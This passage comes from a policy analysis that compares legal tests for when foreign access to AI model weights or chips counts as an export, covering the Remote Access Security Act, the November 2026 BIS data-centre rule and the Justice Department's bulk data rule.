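The wording excludes ordinary API customers, who run the model only through the developer's filters, and customers who fine-tune a separate version of it. The second item covers sabotage, such as an administrator making the model behave differently for everyone.

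This test matches the danger better than the EDPB's rule. It treats the engineer in Bangalore the same whether the developer or its Indian subsidiary employs her, and it does not cover a host that has an encrypted file but no key. It also gives developers a good reason to build interfaces that prevent copying, since a foreign engineer who works through one may fall outside the test.

This test is unclear because competent engineers may disagree about whether an interface permits copying, and the answer can change overnight. If a researcher found a flaw that would have let any user extract the weights at any time in the past six months, a literal reading of the test would mean that the developer had been making transfers all that time without knowing it. A sensible law would count only the ways of copying that the developer knew about or would have found by reasonable testing, but then courts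 would have to decide what testing is reasonable.

A person can also control a system by instructing someone else who operates it. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes how Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. People handling sensitive data had to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had American "digital escorts" operate the systems on the engineers' instructions. The escorts formally had control, but when they did not understand a command, they could hardly judge whether it was safe, and the engineer in China was really in charge. A control test would have to cover people who direct a session as well as those who type the commands. Congress chose a simpler rule in December 2025 and barred engineers in China and other adversarial countries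 from the work.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would extend the 2018 export-control statute to the use of an item over a network. Under the bill, remote access occurs when all of these conditions are met:

1. A foreign person gets access to an item that is subject to US export jurisdiction.
2. The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
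3. The person is somewhere other than where the item physically is.
4. The Commerce Secretary has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

This definition does not mention borders. A French engineer in Seattle who logs in to a server in Oregon meets the first three conditions, but an American who logs in from Shanghai does not. The definition is close to the June 2026 order to Anthropic and raises the same difficulty of determining who is foreign.

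The bill would give BIS the power to write rules on remote access, but would not itself ban anything. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), BIS could then issue licences and impose penalties. The Commerce Department would have to brief one committee in each chamber on the risk, the method and the economic effects of any planned rule, but would not need the committees' approval.

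An earlier version, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2024, was narrower. It covered only items on the Commerce Control List, referred to using an item's "functions", and gave examples of serious risks, starting with the training of dangerous AI models. The current bill has dropped all three. Removing the limit to listed items matters most for AI models, because weights have had no category on the list since BIS removed 4E091. The current bill could therefore cover weights, which the earlier version would not cover today.

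The U.S. House of Representatives passed the current bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting. All 22 opponents were Republicans, and the debate lasted almost 14 minutes, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it in June. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick had gone to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House sponsor, Mike Lawler, also offered the text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

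Part of the idea may become law sooner. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) announced that the Senate's defence bill included a measure requiring the Commerce Department to certify, before approving some chip exports, that they would not facilitate remote access by unauthorised parties. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach this measure and two others to the final defence bill. It now has language, backed by McCormick, against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. As Faisal describes it, that language is about chips, so it would not give the department power over access to models.

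Supporters see remote access as a loophole. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Bill Huizenga said of China's access to American technology that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The argument works well for chips, because a company that rents a thousand of them for three months can train a model and keep it, much as if it had owned the chips. It works less well for API access to a model, because the customer gets neither the weights nor the freedom to remove the filters.

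Nobody spoke against the bill, so the case against it has to come mostly from its text. The bill names no country and defines remote access as access by "a foreign person", but Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it defined it as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. Baumgartner may have been describing how he expected officials to use the power, but a later Commerce Secretary could use it against a British hospital or a Canadian software company.

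The bill also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but does not make clear whether the user's or the provider's negligence counts. Because the bill requires a finding of serious risk, the law firm Baker McKenzie infers that it may not affect every online software or computing service. Even so, a company could not work out its duties from the statute alone and would have to wait for the Secretary's finding and the rules that followed.

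### The customer's home country

The chip rule of 19 November 2026 depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters. Morrison Foerster explains that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance.

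Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,980 × 8 = about 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

So a data centre in Malaysia could rent about 760 H200s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. BIS adds together the computing power at "linked" data centres, which share work and copy data as one system. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and then switches to Chinese customers, the switch can require a licence even though no chip has moved.

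The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The headquarters test is practical because a seller can look up a corporate customer's parent much more easily than it can check the nationality of everyone who types a prompt. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the test to a November 2023 rule on chip shipments, so it isn't new to the industry.

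The most disputed part covers existing services. Data centres that were above the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd because the rule's legal basis is control over the movement and use of chips, but BIS is requiring a licence to keep selling a service and threatening to withhold future chips from those who don't get one.

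Operators have some reason to feel misled. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. In its May 2026 guidance, it told genuine data centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using the chips they had. BIS could answer that the November rule is that notice. But Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also makes "significant but contestable" claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier services to Chinese companies. A company that followed official advice in 2025 could fairly object to BIS treating its conduct as unlawful now. Critics can also quote Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats in the January debate and said that the law did not explicitly cover remote access.

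BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of those comments.

If a legislature applied this test to models, a developer would make a transfer by giving access to an organisation based in a listed country. The 12,000,000 limit would have to be cut to zero for weights. It suits training, which needs a great many chips, but running a model needs far fewer. Eight H200s in one server have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model, so the 760 chips that fall under the limit could run about 95 copies.

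The location of a user's headquarters is also only a rough guide to the danger the user poses. The test would cover a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary that wanted help with a manual, but not a criminal group in a friendly country. It would also not cover the developer's own engineer, even if she lived in Shanghai, because her employer is Irish. BIS used a wider test in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licences for selling H200s to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of them.

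### Listed risks and fixed security rules

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, which took effect in April 2025, combines a list of countries with specified security requirements. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule restricts dealings with "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned from those countries, the foreign staff of such companies, and foreigners who live mainly in those countries. It applies only above certain amounts of data, such as the health data of more than 10,000 Americans or the genomes of more than 100.

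The rule's definition of access includes the ability to obtain, read, copy, decrypt or edit data, so an unused login can be enough. A company must also ignore its own security measures when deciding whether a covered person has access. The rule therefore still applies when the data is encrypted, and the company has to use encryption to comply with the rule rather than to claim an exemption.

American companies may not sell the data to covered persons, but they may take one on as a supplier, employee or investor if they meet requirements written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. These include an inventory of systems, secure logins, access logs, and enough masking, encryption or other protection to keep the covered person from seeing the data in readable form. The company must also arrange a yearly audit.

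For weights, a legislature could name the countries and specify the security measures that anyone there must work under, such as an interface that prevents copying and a cap on outgoing data. This would be much easier for a developer than a transfer impact assessment, because the government would judge each country once, using intelligence that no company has. Developers would not need Chinese lawyers to predict what officials in Beijing might do. The rule would also cover the employee in Shanghai, whom neither the EDPB's rule nor the headquarters test covers.

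The drawback is rigidity. The most capable attackers RAND describes can reach a server in Ireland from anywhere, and a list of six countries may encourage developers to be less careful about the others. Security requirements can also go out of date. A standard written in 2024 and never revised might omit confidential computing, which was not ready for production then. Listing a country is also a diplomatic statement, so governments may be slow to add one that they need for other reasons.

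### The cases under each test

The table applies all the tests to the six arrangements for weight access and to ordinary API use. It assumes that the foreign country is on the relevant lists, since otherwise every answer in the last two columns would be "no". It also assumes that the Commerce Secretary has found that using the model poses a serious risk, that the employee is Irish, and that the headquarters test has no minimum amount.

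| Arrangement | Remote-access rule | Copying | Control | Use | Home country | Listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee lives and works abroad | No | Only once she copies the weights | Yes, if she can copy them | Yes, when she logs in | No | Yes |
| Foreign subsidiary has administrator rights | Yes | Only once it copies the weights | Yes | Yes, when it logs in | Yes, if its own head office is there | Yes |
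| Host stores encrypted weights without the key | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Host runs the model | Yes | Yes, unless special hardware keeps it out | Yes, unless special hardware keeps it out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluator has white-box access | Unclear | Only if it gets a usable copy | Depends on the interface | Yes | Yes | Depends on the interface |
| Engineer takes a laptop on a business trip | No | Yes, if it holds readable weights | Yes, if it holds weights or a login that permits copying | Only if she logs in | No | No |
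| Ordinary API use | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Used alone, the use test would cover a customer who asks the model an everyday question but not the host, which has the weights in its own building and so doesn't reach them over a network. This gap matters less under the bill, which would add to the existing export rules, because supplying readable weights to the host is already an export.

The copying and control tests give the same answer for the host that runs the model, the host that only stores it, and ordinary API use. They give different answers for people who could take a copy but haven't. The listed-risk test covers most of those people if they live in a country the test applies to, but it doesn't cover the engineer on a business trip, because she doesn't live there.

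### Ways around them

A developer could avoid the copying test by keeping the weights in its home country and giving foreign staff full use of them there. This would not avoid the control test, and the remaining workarounds, such as the digital escorts, are harder to arrange. The control test is probably the hardest of the tests to avoid by rearranging a business without lying to anyone.

The headquarters test is easier to avoid. A Chinese company could move its head office to Singapore, or its founders could start a new company there with no Chinese parent. An independent firm could also rent the chips and resell the computing power. However, the November rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a listed company, so a data centre that knows about the resale would still need a licence. A customer could also split the work among five unconnected data centres, each providing 11 million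 units, which would give it about 3,500 H200s in total.

The Justice Department's rule deals with one route of this kind. Americans who sell covered data to a foreign buyer in an unlisted country must have the buyer promise not to pass it to a listed country or a covered person. A similar promise from a foreign host of model weights would be useful, but it would do little to stop a thief and nothing once the weights were public.

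Any test that depends on who the user is will be weak against people who lie. This weakness is greatest when officials apply the use test to ordinary API accounts, because giving a false name is easy. Lying is harder for a company that wants administrator rights to a model, because it must first sign a contract and answer many questions.

### Research and outside evaluation

Suppose a British institute with 20 staff, one of them a Chinese citizen who lives in London, wants to examine a model's activations on an American developer's servers. The institute needs no permission under the headquarters test, because it is based in Britain. It also needs none under the listed-risk test, because the Chinese employee doesn't live in a listed country. The copying test allows the work as long as nobody obtains a usable copy.

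Under the use test, the institute would need a licence for any model that the Secretary has found risky. Replacing the Chinese researcher would make no difference, because the institute is itself a foreign person. The models that most need outside testing are also the most likely to be found risky, so this test could do real harm to safety work unless BIS exempted evaluators from the start.

The control test is less predictable here. With a well-built interface, the institute's access might not count as a transfer. But evaluators often ask for a version of the model with the safety filters off, and providing one would be a transfer under the third part of the test, even if the weights were secure. A legislature could exempt government-approved evaluators. The Justice Department's rule has a comparable exemption for work done under a federal grant or contract.

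The list-based tests place little burden on researchers in allied countries but a heavy one on anyone working with Chinese institutions. Some people will see that as the purpose of these tests. The burden would still make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to evaluate a model together, which could be valuable if both governments ever wanted to verify the same safety claim.

### Detecting a breach

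Copying is the easiest breach to detect, at least over a network, but the developer detects it only when the weights are already leaving. Although control is harder to judge, an inspector can check it before anything is stolen by using a foreign contractor's account to try to copy a fake weight file.

This works only if the inspector knows that the account exists. Dudley and Burke write that top Pentagon officials said they had been unaware of the digital escorts until ProPublica reported on them. Microsoft knew about the escorts, but the Pentagon, despite its power as a customer and its worries about China, had gone years without learning who was maintaining its computers.

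Headquarters tests depend on customer records, and tracking technology is of limited help. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits, and that another of the three measures in the defence bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. Either could show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not, by itself, which company is renting it.

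For the use test, a developer's logs show what a person asked the model but not the person's citizenship. An advantage of the Justice Department's approach is that an outside auditor reviews the company's records every year, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. But the auditor sees only those records, so the audit could miss an account left out of them.
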